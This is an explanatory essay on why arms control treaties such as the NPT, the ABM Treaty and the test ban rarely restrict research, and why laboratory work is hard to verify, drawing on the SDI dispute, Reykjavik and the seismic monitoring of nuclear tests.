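# Why Arms Control Treaties Rarely Restrict Research, and Why Laboratory Work Is Hard to Verify

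## What arms control treaties limit and where research falls

Arms control consists of agreements between states that limit weapons or related activities. Some cap the number of missiles that two rivals may keep. Others ban an entire class of weapon, such as biological or chemical arms, or a single activity, such as exploding a nuclear device. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties for the US Congress, gives practical reasons why governments sign such agreements: early warning of violations, easier military planning and a weaker incentive for an opponent to attack. Critics object that a country restricts itself in return for promises that others may break.

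Nearly all arms control treaties apply late in a weapon's life, restricting its testing, production, deployment or use, and some also restrict its development. They mostly leave scientific research unrestricted, including research that could lead to a better weapon, and several explicitly protect peaceful research. Proposals for treaties that would restrict artificial intelligence research have renewed interest in the reasons for this.

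### The stages from research to use

Basic research seeks knowledge without a particular application in mind, while applied research seeks it for a stated practical purpose. Development turns knowledge into a working device or agent. The later stages are testing, production, deployment with armed forces and use in war.

The plutonium bomb went through all of these stages in less than seven years. Basic research produced the first sign that a uranium nucleus could split in December 1938, when the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Applied research followed once physicists saw that one splitting nucleus might set off others. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a reactor whose successors would make plutonium. Development took place at Los Alamos from 1943, where the main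 problem was how to squeeze a ball of plutonium with explosives so that it would detonate. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, produced the plutonium. The design was tested in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, deployed soon afterwards on the Pacific island of Tinian, and used over Nagasaki on 9 August. The order is only approximate, since Hanford was making plutonium well before the test. Treaties also have no agreed point at which development begins, and the meaning of "development" in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty became the subject of a dispute.

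The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 applies to one stage in this sequence. In Article I, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2019), each party agrees not to carry out any nuclear explosion. The US government's commentary on the article, published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Article I*, lists what remains legal. Weapons scientists may run computer models, study the properties of explosives and fissile materials, and conduct "subcritical" experiments, which use fissile material but stop short of a nuclear explosion. States may also continue to design, develop and produce warheads. On the American reading, the treaty does not cover use in war, so if it had bound the United States in 1945, it would have outlawed only the New Mexico test.

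During the negotiations some delegates wanted to ban preparations for a test as well. According to the same commentary, the conference rejected this as "unnecessary, too difficult to define, and too complicated and costly to verify". The United States also objected because it wanted to be able to resume testing if it ever left the treaty. The episode is therefore mixed evidence. Negotiators worried about definition and cost even at a stage much closer to the explosion than laboratory research, but one government was also protecting an option it valued.

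### How states check compliance

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. States do this in two main ways. National technical means are a state's own tools for monitoring another state from outside its territory, chiefly satellites and other remote sensors. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a place where relevant work may be going on.

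The early nuclear treaties relied on remote monitoring. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed a complete test ban but could not agree on the number of inspections. Their 1963 treaty therefore covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where remote sensors could detect a test, but not underground explosions. The ABM Treaty of 1972 also depended on national technical means. Its text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, prohibits each side from interfering with the other's monitoring or deliberately hiding things from it.

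The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, introduced large-scale on-site inspections. The text at the Reagan Library (1987) allows each side 20 inspections a year of bases and support facilities for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. Each side could also watch the gates of one of the other's missile plants around the clock, at Votkinsk in Russia and at Magna, Utah. To aid satellite monitoring, for up to three years either side could ask the other to open the roofs of the shelters at a base for longer-range mobile missiles and display the missiles in the open within six hours of the request.

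Mayhew and colleagues explain that the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow were concerned with weapons ready for use in a surprise attack, so they mainly counted missiles, submarines and bombers. They counted warheads only indirectly, through agreed rules about how many each type of missile carried. A research programme has no obvious unit to count.

### Six treaties compared

The table sets out six of the best-known treaties in order of date.

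| Treaty | What it bans | Research in the text | How parties check compliance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Manufacture, acquisition or receipt of nuclear weapons by states without them; transfer by states that have them | Yes, as a right to peaceful nuclear research | Declarations to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with inspections and measurements of nuclear material | In force since 1970 |
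| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer | No | No verification system; consultation, and complaints to the UN Security Council | In force since 1975 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Deployment of missile defences outside agreed areas; development, testing and deployment of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems | No | National technical means | Defunct since US withdrawal in 2002 |
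| INF Treaty (1987) | Possession, production and flight-testing of the missiles it covers | Only in an exemption for research and development launches | National technical means, on-site inspections, monitoring of factory gates | Defunct since US withdrawal in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, retention, transfer, use, and military preparations for use | Yes, as a permitted purpose and as a right | Declarations, routine inspections, and challenge inspections at other sites | In force since 1997 |
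| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Nuclear explosions | Not in the ban; a separate clause protects exchange of scientific data | International monitoring stations and national technical means; on-site inspections only after entry into force | Not in force |

None of the six treaties bans research, but three ban development. The Biological Weapons Convention does so in its first article, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) in *Biological Weapons Convention*, although its negotiators dropped a clause on research. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, also bans development, and the ABM Treaty did so for certain kinds of missile defence. The main prohibitions of the other three treaties do not mention development. They start at manufacture, at production and flight-testing,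 or at the explosion.

The INF Treaty made special provision for research. It let each side keep up to 35 launchers for rockets carrying experimental objects if the launchers stood at listed research and development sites and the other side received ten days' notice of each launch. Those sites were exempt from inspection.

Governments can care a good deal about where a prohibition begins. The INF Treaty banned the production and flight-testing of missiles of a certain range, so engineers could do a lot of work before either. In 2017, when the United States was accusing Russia of breaking the treaty, Congress wanted to respond with an American missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) reports that the House of Representatives asked for a "program of record to develop" a road-mobile cruise missile of the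 forbidden range, while the Senate asked for a research and development programme. Congress settled on research and development, with $58 million, and Russia Matters describes the choice as a way to avoid violating the letter of the treaty.

The three treaties in force have very wide membership. All but four states take part in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. The Biological Weapons Convention had 183 parties in January 2021, according to international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov's introductory note for the United Nations.

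The two missile treaties ended when the United States left them. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, it gave notice on the ABM Treaty in December 2001 and withdrew six months later to build a national missile defence. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019 after years of accusations on both sides.

The test ban treaty is not in force, but states have mostly behaved as if it were. CTBTO (2026), the body that prepares for its enforcement, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but the treaty needs ratification by 44 named states to take effect. Nine of them have not ratified it: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999 by 51 to 48, and Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Most of the monitoring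 network already operates, though inspectors have no right yet to visit a suspected test site. CTBTO has counted ten occasions of testing since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) that one state's return to testing could set off tests by others.

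### Omission, right and prohibition

A treaty can leave research out, protect it or forbid it. The first two are easy to confuse because both allow research to continue.

Uranium enrichment can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention it. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, writes that the treaty generally permits enrichment as long as nobody uses it to make weapons. During the negotiations, several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out a right to such technology, but the conference did not adopt them. States may therefore enrich uranium under IAEA safeguards, but they cannot demand that others supply the equipment.

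Peaceful nuclear research has stronger protection. In UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, Article IV preserves an "inalienable right" of all parties "to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". To respect that right, Article III requires inspectors to avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development. Goodman, who spent thirty years at the US State Department, stresses that Article IV recognises a right states already had and does not enlarge it. States must comply with the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons and accept international monitoring when they exercise the right, and a secret programme loses the protection.

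A theoretical study of bomb design by a state without nuclear weapons is hardly peaceful, so Article IV does not protect it. It is less clear whether Article II forbids such a study, because the acts that article bans are receiving weapons, manufacturing or otherwise acquiring them, and seeking or receiving help with manufacture. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Treaties and Agreements* takes the ban to cover "even pursuing" a nuclear weapons capability, which is broader than the treaty's wording.

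The Chemical Weapons Convention protects research through its definition of a weapon. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes listed by the OPCW, the organisation that administers the convention, include research and work on protection against chemical attack. A plant able to make less than one tonne a year of the relevant chemicals also falls outside the definition of a chemical weapons production facility. Article XI includes a right "to conduct research with" chemicals, subject to the rest of the convention. It also bars parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that would impede chemical knowledge for peaceful purposes and are incompatible with their obligations under the convention, according to the text in the U.S. Departments of State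 and Commerce's *Article XI Economic and Technological Development*.

Arms control treaties rarely ban research expressly, but the treaties that make Africa and Central Asia nuclear-weapon-free zones forbid their parties to research nuclear explosive devices.

### Possible explanations

One possible reason arms control treaties rarely restrict research is that nobody can reliably predict which research will lead to a weapon. A ban would therefore either cover a lot of harmless science or miss the research that leads to weapons. Hahn and Strassmann, for example, were not looking for a bomb when they discovered nuclear fission.

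Dual use is a separate difficulty that remains even when everyone knows what the research can do. The same knowledge, equipment and materials serve peaceful and hostile ends, so a ban on hostile work may also stop peaceful work. Zanders and French (1999) point out in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that many civilian chemical factories and research establishments could easily switch to weapons work.

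The remaining explanations concern verification. Laboratory work may have weak signatures, meaning it leaves few observable traces, such as buildings, purchases or emissions, that point to a particular activity. Inspectors might therefore need to go inside and see so much, including military and commercial secrets, that governments would refuse them entry. Even willing governments might find it too expensive to inspect enough laboratories often enough to matter.

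Poor verification cannot be the whole reason states left research out of treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons but has no verification system, so states have been willing to prohibit things they had no agreed way to check. Governments may also have wanted to keep the research for themselves, much as the United States wanted to keep its ability to test.

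## Drawing the line at field tests and explosions

A treaty that bans the development of a weapon needs to specify where development begins. Article V of the ABM Treaty banned the development of mobile and space-based missile defences, but the treaty does not define "develop". Work on fixed, land-based defences could continue at agreed test ranges, where each side could keep up to 15 launchers, according to NTI's *ABM Treaty*.

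Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, defined "development" for the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1972. He said the ban on development applied only once a component had left the laboratory and engineers had started field tests of a prototype or a "breadboard" model, a rough working assembly that shows whether a design functions. Earlier work, including laboratory testing, remained legal. Smith gave verification as an important reason for this definition, since national technical means would have trouble detecting laboratory work. He added that the Soviet delegation understood the word in the same way.

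Smith's testimony is unusually direct evidence that verification shaped the treatment of research in an arms control treaty. But he was defending an agreement he had negotiated, and his government had other motives. According to Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, the government instructed its delegation in August 1971 to seek a ban on developing and testing futuristic mobile defences, but to leave room for new kinds of fixed ones, such as land-based lasers, which looked promising at the time. It also told the negotiators not to advertise the loophole.

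Some research even helped the treaty work. John Pike, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Clarifying ABM Treaty Ambiguities* (1987), argued that each side had to study missile defences in order to design decoys and other countermeasures. A government that trusted its countermeasures had less reason to build more missiles. But too much work on defences would prepare a country for breakout, a rapid move from permitted activity to a banned capability.

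The Federation of American Scientists estimated that a typical weapon took about five years to get from conception to its first field test, another five to reach an initial operating capability, and two to five more to become fully operational. It concluded that a limit on deployment alone gave at most five years' warning, while limits on development and testing might give ten. On these figures, the ABM Treaty left the first five years of a weapon's life unrestricted and was meant to delay everything after that.

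### The dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced plans for a defence against ballistic missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, notes that officials still described it as purely a research programme in October 1985, and that the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty did not limit research. But many of the proposed systems would have put weapons in orbit, and engineers would eventually want to test them there.

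On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty already allowed the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts". His position became known as the broad reading. Under the older, restrictive reading, Article V banned the development and testing of all space-based and other mobile defences, whatever their technology.

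The broad reading rested on how the treaty's articles fit together. Article II describes an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, took this to mean that the treaty's ordinary rules covered only those three kinds of equipment. In his view, lasers and other new devices came under a separate text, Agreed Statement D, which required the parties to discuss limits if either created systems "based on other physical principles". He read the statement as dealing with deployment and not forbidding testing. He also argued that it would be redundant if Articles III and V already covered such devices.

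The negotiating record offered some support for this. In the autumn of 1971 the Soviet draft of Article II defined a missile defence by its components, and Soviet negotiators kept objecting to limits on unspecified future systems. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* also argued, on practical grounds, that some important SDI projects needed long planning, which could begin only once the government had adopted the broad reading as policy.

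Harbour finds the restrictive reading much stronger. The word "currently" in Article II would have no purpose if the list of components were permanent. Statement D refers to future "ABM systems" based on other principles, so the term cannot mean only the equipment of 1972. In September 1971 the Americans dropped an explicit reference to new devices from the draft of Article V after Viktor Karpov, the Soviet negotiator, agreed that the remaining words covered "any type of present or future components". From 1979 until the broad reading was announced, the US government also used the restrictive reading in its annual arms control statements.

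The programme never operated under the broad reading. Eight days after McFarlane's interview, Secretary of State George Shultz called that reading "fully justified" but said that SDI would keep to the restrictive one. Congress then refused to fund tests outside the restrictive reading in the 1987 and 1988 fiscal years. Both camps accepted throughout that laboratory research was legal. They disagreed only about the stages between the laboratory and deployment.

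### Testing the parts of a weapon

Even the restrictive reading left a good deal of room for testing, because Article V applied to missile defence systems and their "components". Smith had explained when the ban started, but not how much of a weapon an object had to be to be covered. The Reagan administration held that many SDI experiments involved only subcomponents, or "adjuncts", which could not do the work of a component, and that engineers could therefore test them in the field.

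One such adjunct was the Airborne Optical System, a Boeing 767 carrying an infrared telescope to track incoming warheads. An air-based component would have been illegal, but the administration argued that the system was not one because the aircraft could not stay up long enough, its equipment could not process enough data, and it could not replace a missile defence radar on its own.

The Federation of American Scientists disputed all of these arguments. The 767 could fly for about ten hours, roughly as long as the radar aircraft that the United States used for air defence. Contractors had calculated that fewer than forty 767s would be enough for a working system. The aircraft's data-processing capacity depended on software and communications that Soviet satellites could not inspect. Most missile defences used several sensors rather than one working alone. The early American Nike-Zeus system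 had four types of radar, none of which would have counted as a component by the administration's logic.

The federation nevertheless conceded that neither the treaty's text nor the public record of the negotiations clearly settled the question. This is a serious weakness of drawing the line at field tests, because outsiders may see a test clearly and still disagree about what the tested object is. If each part is harmless by itself, a government can field-test the parts one after another and learn much of what it would learn from testing the whole.

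### The laboratory at Reykjavik

The Soviet government at first wanted to ban all research on missile defence. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told US Senator Gary Hart in January 1985 that research was "ninety percent" of the process of developing a weapon. Soviet negotiators then struggled to say which research they meant. The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* attributes the confusion partly to their use of Soviet terms to describe the American weapons process. Early on they proposed to ban the "experimental model". In Soviet usage this generally meant a device that a scientific institute built to show that a technology or weapon concept was feasible, so the ban would have reached well into what Americans called research.

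By the autumn the Soviet position had moved close to Smith's, for the same reason. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Mikhail Gorbachev told visiting senators in September 1985 that "you can't verify what's going on in the brain," but that verification became possible once work went beyond the laboratory to mock-ups, models and contracts with defence companies. A month later the negotiator Yuli Kvitsinsky said more bluntly that "what cannot be observed does not exist."

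Gorbachev proposed this line at his summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records his offer at the final session. Both countries would give up their right to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. They would halve their strategic offensive arms in the first five years and eliminate the rest in the next five. In return, they would ban tests in space of all space components of missile defence, "except research and testing conducted in laboratories". Reagan accepted the ten years and came close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons, but his last written proposal left out the reference to laboratories. Gorbachev asked whether the omission was deliberate, and Reagan said it was.

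Reagan gave several reasons. He had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and conservative critics were already attacking him for making concessions. He believed the treaty allowed more than laboratory work. He also wanted a defence in reserve in case some future "madman" built nuclear missiles after the superpowers had scrapped theirs. On technical grounds, he objected that research begins in the laboratory but "then you must go outdoors" to try out the results. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), the Soviet record, also shows him saying that experiments and research cannot always stay inside.

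Gorbachev feared that if the Americans spent ten years testing in space while the Soviet Union destroyed its missiles, they would be ready to deploy a defence when the period ended in 1996. Neither he nor Reagan was proposing to deploy anything sooner. They disagreed about how far a country could prepare in the meantime, and both treated the step from laboratory to field test as the one that mattered. The talks ended without an agreement, and each man complained that the other had let it fail over one word, "laboratory".

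It was not even clear what that word meant. Gorbachev's written text restricted only tests in space, but in conversation he insisted that all the work stay in laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* described his position as an amendment to the treaty that would permit only laboratory research on missile defence. That would have outlawed the field tests of fixed, land-based defences that the treaty allowed. After the summit, Soviet officials said this had never been their position.

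The word "laboratory" could also mean more than a building. During the talks, Gorbachev offered to let the text cover mock-ups, prototypes and samples, as long as they remained in laboratories. Two weeks later, Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, went further. The CIA's *Soviet Statements on SDI Since Reykjavik* (1986) cites press reports that he would permit some tests in space because scientists regarded manned space stations as orbital laboratories. Another Soviet official said the two sides could clarify and agree on what laboratory testing meant.

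Smith had exempted laboratories because outsiders could not see into them, but that reasoning does not settle the case of the space station. Outsiders can track a station from the ground, but they cannot easily tell what the crew is testing. If "laboratory" means a place, a government can build a very large one or put one in orbit. Defining it as an early stage of work would require inspectors to judge how far the work has progressed, which the treaty's negotiators had tried to avoid.

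### Numbers in place of definitions

After Reykjavik, some Soviet and American scientists tried to get rid of the definitions. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov proposed this to Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, in a conversation recorded in another U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*. The two countries would choose a measurable property for each technology, such as the brightness of a laser, and agree on a limit. Research below the limit could go ahead, even in space. A laser above it could still be tested on the ground outside a laboratory, but not in orbit. Nitze replied that the treaty did not define "component" for the new technologies, which was the problem Velikhov was trying to solve.

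The treaty already worked this way for radars. It counted a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically, as large if its power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. The Federation of American Scientists proposed similar limits for newer technologies.

| Technology | Proposed limit | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers | Brightness of 10¹⁹ watts or joules per steradian, a measure of how tightly the beam concentrates its power or energy | Monitoring stations near laser sites |
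| Interceptors | Above an altitude of 40 km, no test approach within 10 km of a target at more than 10 metres per second | National technical means |
| Mirrors for lasers and sensors, and windows for airborne telescopes | Area of 5 square metres | National technical means, with covers removed at intervals |
| Nuclear reactors in orbit | 5 kg of plutonium-239 or uranium-235 per satellite | Radiation monitors beside the rocket before launch |
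| Large radars | An agreed total, perhaps fifteen, and a maximum distance from the border | Satellite observation during construction, which takes years |

A further rule would have capped each country's launches at 300 tons of payload a year, to prevent the secret deployment of a defence in space.

The federation chose the numbers to gain time. It thought that an effective anti-missile laser would need to be hundreds or thousands of times brighter than the limit allowed. American military lasers had been growing a hundred times brighter every five years, so even a thousandfold gap would close in about seven and a half years at that rate. The speed limit for interceptors was low enough to stop a weapon from striking its target but high enough to let spacecraft dock.

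Numerical limits also have problems. An interceptor's size was a fair guide to its power until engineers built much smaller homing sensors. A very bright laser may be small and hard to find. The federation also warned that a satellite telescope good enough to police some of these limits might be usable in a missile defence. No one proposed a numerical limit on battle management, the computing that would match interceptors to targets. The federation considered it the hardest part of a missile defence to build, and the ABM Treaty had not limited it because both parties thought such limits would be difficult or impossible to verify.

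Technical objections did not decide the matter, however. A government that hopes to test a weapon has little reason to help set a numerical limit that would prohibit the test. The two governments set up a working group in January 1987 to discuss which activities the treaty allowed, but the American delegation had orders to restate the broad reading and not to explore Soviet compromises.

The treaty's limits on field testing held for thirty years, until the United States had missile defence work it badly wanted to test outside the laboratory. NTI reports that a Pentagon review in July 2001 found that planned tests involving ship-based interceptors and airborne lasers could violate the treaty. American officials said at the time that the treaty did not prevent laboratory work, and an analysis published by PBS argued that development of a national missile defence could continue for many years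 without a violation. President George W. Bush withdrew anyway, saying that the United States would then be free to do the research, testing and development needed to find out whether a defence could work.

### Why outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion

Nuclear test bans prohibit nuclear explosions, which are much harder to hide or misdescribe. A nuclear device releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. An explosion in the air produces a distinctive double flash of light, very low-frequency sound and radioactive debris. The sound of an underwater explosion can cross an ocean. An underground explosion crushes the surrounding rock and sends out seismic waves that instruments can record thousands of kilometres away.

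Earthquakes also produce seismic waves, but in a different pattern. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, whereas an earthquake occurs when two masses of rock slide past each other. To tell them apart, seismologists compare compressional waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with waves that travel along the surface. For compressional waves of the same strength, an explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake does. Radioactive xenon may then leak through cracks in the rock and confirm that the explosion was nuclear. The monitoring system for the 1996 test ban has a planned network of 321 stations: 170 seismic, 80 for airborne radioactivity, 60 for low-frequency sound in the air and 11 for sound in the oceans. North Korea's first test, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, the equivalent of a thousand tonnes of TNT. Seismic stations around the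 world detected it, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected xenon that matched it.

Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion from its magnitude. For hard rock a common formula is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A one-kiloton explosion registers about 4.45, and cutting the yield by a factor of ten lowers the magnitude by only 0.75. The formula assumes that the rock fits tightly around the device. A tester can weaken the signal by firing the device in a large underground cavity. In 1966 the United States tried this in a Mississippi salt dome with a device of 0.38 kilotons, and the signal shrank by a factor of about 70.

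The constant in the formula depends on geology, which caused a long quarrel over an earlier treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit, but many seismologists thought the government had misread the signals. Hot rock deep beneath the Nevada test site absorbs seismic waves, while the older, colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them well, so a formula based on Nevada overstated Soviet yields. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990 with new rules for on-site measurement. The numerical limit had not prevented a dispute, but scientists could help resolve it by experiment, which would not have been possible in the dispute over whether the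 Boeing 767 was a component.

### Replacing nuclear tests with simulation

The United States last exploded a nuclear device in September 1992. It has built a large programme, called stockpile stewardship, on the laboratory work that the 1996 treaty leaves legal. The programme aims to keep warheads reliable without nuclear tests.

A modern thermonuclear warhead works in two stages. In the first, chemical explosives squeeze a hollow plutonium shell, the pit, until a chain reaction begins, and a little fusion fuel inside boosts the explosion. Radiation from this stage then compresses and ignites the second. Computer programs divide the warhead into small cells and calculate, step by step, how material, heat and neutrons move among them. The results depend on how well the programmers know how plutonium and other materials behave at enormous pressures and temperatures, and much of this cannot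 be derived from theory alone.

Different experiments each supply part of the missing data. At Los Alamos, powerful X-ray machines photograph mock implosions that use another heavy metal in place of plutonium. Subcritical experiments beneath the Nevada desert use real plutonium. The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams at tiny capsules of fusion fuel. In December 2022 one capsule released 3.15 megajoules of energy after the lasers delivered 2.05, so physicists could study a fusion burn in a laboratory. Technicians also take warheads apart each year to look for signs of ageing.

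Scientists check simulation programs against the records of more than a thousand American nuclear tests. If a program reproduces the results of old tests, they can have some confidence in what it predicts for a slightly altered or aged version of a tested warhead. That confidence falls the more a design differs from those tested. Simulation therefore works best as a substitute for testing in countries that have already done many tests. It still has some value to a newcomer, which is presumably why the 2015 nuclear agreement barred Iran from simulating nuclear explosions.

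Laboratories can also improve a weapon without changing its nuclear parts. The United States gave the W76 warhead on its submarine missiles a new fuze, which adjusts the height of the explosion to compensate for errors in aim. This made the warhead much better at destroying hardened missile silos. No test ban applied, because the engineers had changed only the timing of the explosion.

### India's objection

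India raised this problem before the treaty was finished. Arundhati Ghose, its ambassador to the negotiations, argued in June 1996 that the established nuclear powers could go on refining their weapons without nuclear explosions, using subcritical experiments, lasers and computer simulations that drew on data from past tests. India wanted a treaty that would end the development of nuclear weapons, and it thought this one would only ban a method that the leading powers no longer needed.

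Later American practice supports a good part of the argument. But a ban on weapons development in laboratories would have had to cover computer centres and small experiments that no seismic station can detect. India also had other reasons to refuse the treaty. It objected that the treaty set no timetable for disarmament and could not take effect without India's ratification, and it wanted to keep its nuclear option open. In May 1998 India announced five nuclear tests, and its government said that they had provided useful data for computer simulations and the ability to carry out subcritical experiments. India had thus turned to the laboratory methods that Ghose accused others of exploiting. Its experience supports her technical point, but also shows that this laboratory work began with explosive tests.

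### The disputes over zero yield

The 1996 treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. During the negotiations, the United States at first wanted to permit nuclear experiments with a yield equal to about four pounds of TNT, while Russia and France sought allowances measured in tons. In August 1995, President Bill Clinton endorsed a ban with no allowance. Under the American interpretation, the treaty bans any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small the yield.

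This zero-yield rule is simple to state, and it prevents laboratories from working upwards from a permitted minimum. However, it also sets the legal limit far below what distant instruments can reliably detect. Smith's definition of development covered only work that satellites could help verify. The test ban goes further, and the gap between what it prohibits and what can be detected has led to accusations for years. American officials have claimed since 2019 that Russia has probably conducted tests with some nuclear yield, which Russia denies.

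On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not make clear what kind of test he meant. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would check the other parts of a weapon and not involve nuclear explosions. Such tests are legal under the treaty and had been going on for decades.

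In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had tried to muffle the signal. China rejected the accusation. Another American official then cited a magnitude 2.75 seismic event near the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. The test ban organisation found two very small events there, twelve seconds apart, but said the data were not enough to establish their cause. Its network is designed to detect nuclear explosions of roughly 500 tonnes or more.

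A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an explosion of about five tonnes under the hard-rock formula, though the formula becomes rough at such small sizes. If the Chinese muffled an explosion as effectively as the Americans did in Mississippi, its yield could have been close to 400 tonnes. The event could also have been a mining blast or a small earthquake. Inspectors might find out by drilling at the site for radioactive material, but they still have no right to go there.

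### How far a test ban slows research

The effect of a test ban depends heavily on what a country wants to build and what it already knows. A simple fission bomb may need no nuclear test. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, which fired one piece of uranium into another, had never been tested as a complete weapon. South Africa later built six bombs on the same principle without a confirmed test of any.

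More complicated designs are harder to confirm without a test explosion. India described one of its 1998 devices as thermonuclear, but K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped prepare the tests, said in 2009 that it had fallen well short of its intended yield and that India needed to test again. The government disagreed and kept to its moratorium. More laboratory work was unlikely to settle the question as convincingly as another explosion. North Korea, which never signed the treaty, conducted six tests between 2006 and 2017, and their yields rose from less than a kiloton to well over a hundred.

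A ban on nuclear tests is most effective against research that uses the explosion itself. One SDI project at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California tried to build a laser that would turn the energy of a nuclear bomb into beams of X-rays to destroy missiles. Scientists could calculate how the laser might behave, but they could test it only by setting off a bomb underground. A complete test ban would have ended those experiments without mentioning lasers or research.

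A partial ban may just move the work elsewhere. After the 1963 treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, the United States conducted most of its nuclear tests underground, under safeguards that also kept its weapons laboratories busy. The 1996 treaty prohibited underground tests too, and the established powers turned to simulation, guided by decades of test data. A country starting now would have to rely on simulations with much less data to check them against, or set off an explosion that the rest of the world would probably detect.

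## Unpredictable results and the fear of surprise

Governments might leave research out of treaties even if inspectors could see into every laboratory. A treaty has to describe what it bans, but nobody can say in advance which research will yield a weapon. A government that gives up a line of research may also be surprised by a rival that continued it. Governments may therefore accept limits on weapons but keep their research in case the treaty fails or someone makes a new discovery.

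The claim about prediction has caused the most argument, because it depends on where weapons come from.

### Where new weapons come from

In 1977 the physicist Kosta Tsipis argued that a major weapon often appears when several seemingly unrelated technologies mature and somebody combines them. He called this the "building block" principle. The Polaris missile submarine needed a nuclear reactor small enough for a hull and inertial guidance, which tracks position by measuring acceleration. The modern cruise missile combined miniature electronics with a small, efficient jet engine. Tsipis concluded that governments rarely start by ordering a major weapon. Instead, research produces possible systems, and leaders choose which to fund. He wanted arms control to begin at that early choice, which would require constantly monitoring a broad range of technologies.

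If Tsipis was right, a treaty that restricted research would have to restrict work on reactors and jet engines before anyone thought of using them in submarines or missiles. The same difficulty arises with artificial intelligence. Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence from 1960 to 1966, went further, writing that ideas for new weapons came from technicians in the laboratories and that military chiefs mostly passed them on.

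The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg disagreed with both men. In his *Conclusion* (1984), the last chapter of a long study for the Swedish government, he called Zuckerman's view "fatuous", because political and military leaders had put the scientists in the laboratories and paid them. He accepted that a weapon combines work from many fields. But governments choose the capabilities they want, put questions to scientists and allocate money accordingly. The American, Soviet, British and Chinese nuclear weapons all began with government orders.

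American spending figures support his view. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Research* (1998) reports that the Pentagon had spent an average of $36 billion a year on research, development and testing over the previous decade. More than 80 per cent went to developing or demonstrating specific military systems and their components, so the funders knew what most of the work was for. The remainder included $4 billion to $5 billion a year for more fundamental science and technology, where results are harder to foresee. Military budgets also leave out discoveries made without a military purpose, such as nuclear fission, though the bomb project that followed was deliberate.

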